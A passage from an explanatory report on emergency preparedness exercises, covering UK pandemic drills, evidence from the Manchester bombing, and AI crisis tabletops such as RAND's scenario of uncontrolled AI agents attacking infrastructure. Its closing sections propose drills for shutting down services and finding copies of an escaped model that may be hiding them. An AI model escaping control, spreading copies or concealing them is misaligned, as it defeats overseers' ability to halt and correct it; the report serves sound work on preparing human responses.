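Officials used the early findings in the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* of March 2026, and scheduled the full report for winter 2026. According to National Health Executive, the strategy promises a ready-made bill with options for different kinds of pathogen, and larger stocks of testing supplies. It came five months after the exercise, which is quick compared with Cygnus, but the bill and the larger stocks are still only promises. The inquiry recommends a UK-wide exercise at least every three years,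 which would give officials a deadline for showing what they had finished. It also recommends that outside experts challenge the scenario, which might have caught the late start in Cygnus.

### Whether practice improves the response

Most studies of exercises ask participants how they feel afterwards. In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), Skryabina et al. reviewed 86 studies, about three quarters of them American. After an exercise, people knew their plans better and felt more confident, and organisations had found gaps in their procedures. It was unclear whether the gains lasted or improved a real response, because few studies had looked.

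Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* and still consider the effect of exercises on real emergencies under-researched. Ten of the studies evaluated a single exercise, relying mostly on the opinions of participants and organisers.

Participants' opinions of exercises are usually favourable. After the pandemic tabletops described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared. They may have been right, but high confidence is a doubtful measure of success because an exercise that uncovers serious weaknesses should leave some people less confident than before.

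In March 2017, health staff in Manchester held a tabletop exercise and, a week later, a live exercise about a suicide bombing at the city's airport. On May 22, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 staff who had responded to that year's terrorist attacks, nearly all of them in Manchester, and compared the 36 who had taken part in an exercise with the 50 who had not.

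| Average rating | Exercised | Not exercised |
|---|---|---|
| Own training | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |

Only the difference in training was statistically significant. The researchers made 18 comparisons, so one could easily look significant by chance, but this result remained significant after a correction for this. Practice may still have helped the response, even though the ratings were similar. With so few people, the survey could reliably detect only a difference of about half a point or more. Staff who had practised also helped colleagues who had not, which would have narrowed the gap.

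The interviews are more encouraging. On the night of the bombing, the health service used a new plan for sharing casualties among hospitals, and one responder said it would not have done so without the confidence gained from the live exercise. Twenty-four of the 28 people who attended that exercise said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who attended the tabletop exercise. The researchers call their findings "strong objective evidence", which seems too generous because the findings rest on people's opinions of their own work.

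The hospitals benefited from a plan they had tested, but the public inquiry into the bombing was much more critical of the other emergency services. Firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena. The police officer coordinating the first response was overwhelmed by the number of tasks. An exercise had exposed this danger a year earlier, but the police had not fixed it.

### Exercises with AI scenarios

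In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for a four-hour tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. It held another in September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. The playbook doesn't give anyone the authority to halt a model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wants the government to hold such exercises regularly, include nonprofits in them, and review real incidents.

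The "Day After AGI" exercises run by RAND come closer to an AI emergency. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, with 50 players in all. The players act as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world.

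The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI had acted alone. They could hardly do both, so they asked for faster ways to trace an attack. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting critical infrastructure. Officials could prepare those steps now and take them without waiting for an investigation.

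In every run, the players wanted to shut down selected machines rather than all of them, and doubted that the United States could do it. They also wanted a back channel to China set up before the crisis. They agreed less about the public's role. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

According to Girven, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on one of the other scenarios to recommend better biological surveillance and early warning.

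Other organisations have worked on a smaller scale or published less. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, produced *AI National Security Scenarios* from a full-day discussion it held with the Canadian government in spring 2025. The Future Society, a nonprofit, works with American and European officials to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis. Its description of this work doesn't include the scenarios, participants or results.

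None of these exercises is known to have switched off a working AI service or connected American and Chinese officials, so they are much stronger evidence of what people would like to do in an emergency than of what they could do.

### Invited players and pretend costs

Only 17 of the 50 players in RAND's four runs were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Analysts may know more about AI than cabinet members, but they have less experience of what a president will accept. RAND also invited many of the officials because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so a typical group of senior officials might take the warning less seriously.

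The results depend just as much on the designers' assumptions. In this scenario, AI agents had already spread everywhere by the second turn, so the players had little choice but to look for a way to shut things down. Repeating the scenario shows that different people react to it in similar ways, but not that it is likely to happen. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the runs cannot show whether Beijing would answer a call or believe the caller.

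RAND plans to repeat the scenario with changes, such as letting players trace the attack quickly. Comparing runs with and without that ability would show whether it changes decisions, as long as similar people play both versions.

A player who shuts down half the country's delivery robots in an exercise loses no money and gets no angry calls. The officials who forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026 had to deal with a company that disputed the danger, allies who depended on its models and, later, a lawsuit. Organisers could add some of this pressure by having company lawyers, foreign diplomats and customers play those parts and telling them to argue hard.

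Honest reporting is difficult even when the exercise is realistic. National Academies researchers found that worries about liability and political reactions can discourage insightful reviews. AI companies would have similar worries, because a written account of a failed shutdown could help a plaintiff or a competitor. Staff would have a reason to be frank if regulators agreed not to punish faults found in a drill, as long as the company fixed them by a set date.

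### What an AI drill should measure

A useful drill would produce numbers that officials could compare from year to year, such as the time it takes to reach a named official who can act. Organisers could send ten clearly marked test alerts at random hours, including weekends, and record when someone with authority replies. They should report the slowest response time as well as the median, because if nine replies took ten minutes each and the tenth took 36 hours, the median would still be ten minutes.

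A developer needs a live test to measure how long a service takes to shut down, but the test can be small. The developer could withdraw a model from a group of willing customers and time how long the last server takes to stop responding. Observers should also record which unrelated services failed and how long the restart took.

The main measure of the response to an escaped model is the share of copies that responders have found. Organisers could test this by placing harmless, marked files on 20 rented servers and asking the developer, the cloud companies and an AI security institute to find them. A team with a 95% chance of finding each file, independently of the others, would still miss at least one 64% of the time. In a real escape, that would leave at least one copy of the model running.

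In a real escape, nobody would know the total number of copies, but two teams searching separately could estimate it. Suppose one team finds 15 copies and the other finds 12, with 10 on both lists. Together they have found 17, and the estimated total is 15 × 12 ÷ 10, or 18. The true number could be higher if some copies are hard for both teams to find, as is likely when the system is hiding them.

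Some alerts in the drill should describe alarming results that turn out to be harmless. Otherwise, officials could get a perfect score by halting everything. Counting both unnecessary halts and missed emergencies would show whether decisions got worse as they got faster.

The United States and China could test their incident channel with routine messages, as Washington and Moscow tested the hotline. They would only have to measure how long a duty officer takes to acknowledge each message and how long someone with authority takes to reply.

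Organisers should then repeat the drill and count how many of the old faults remain. A simpler measure is the number of lessons completed, which for Exercise Cygnus was eight out of 22 after 44 months.
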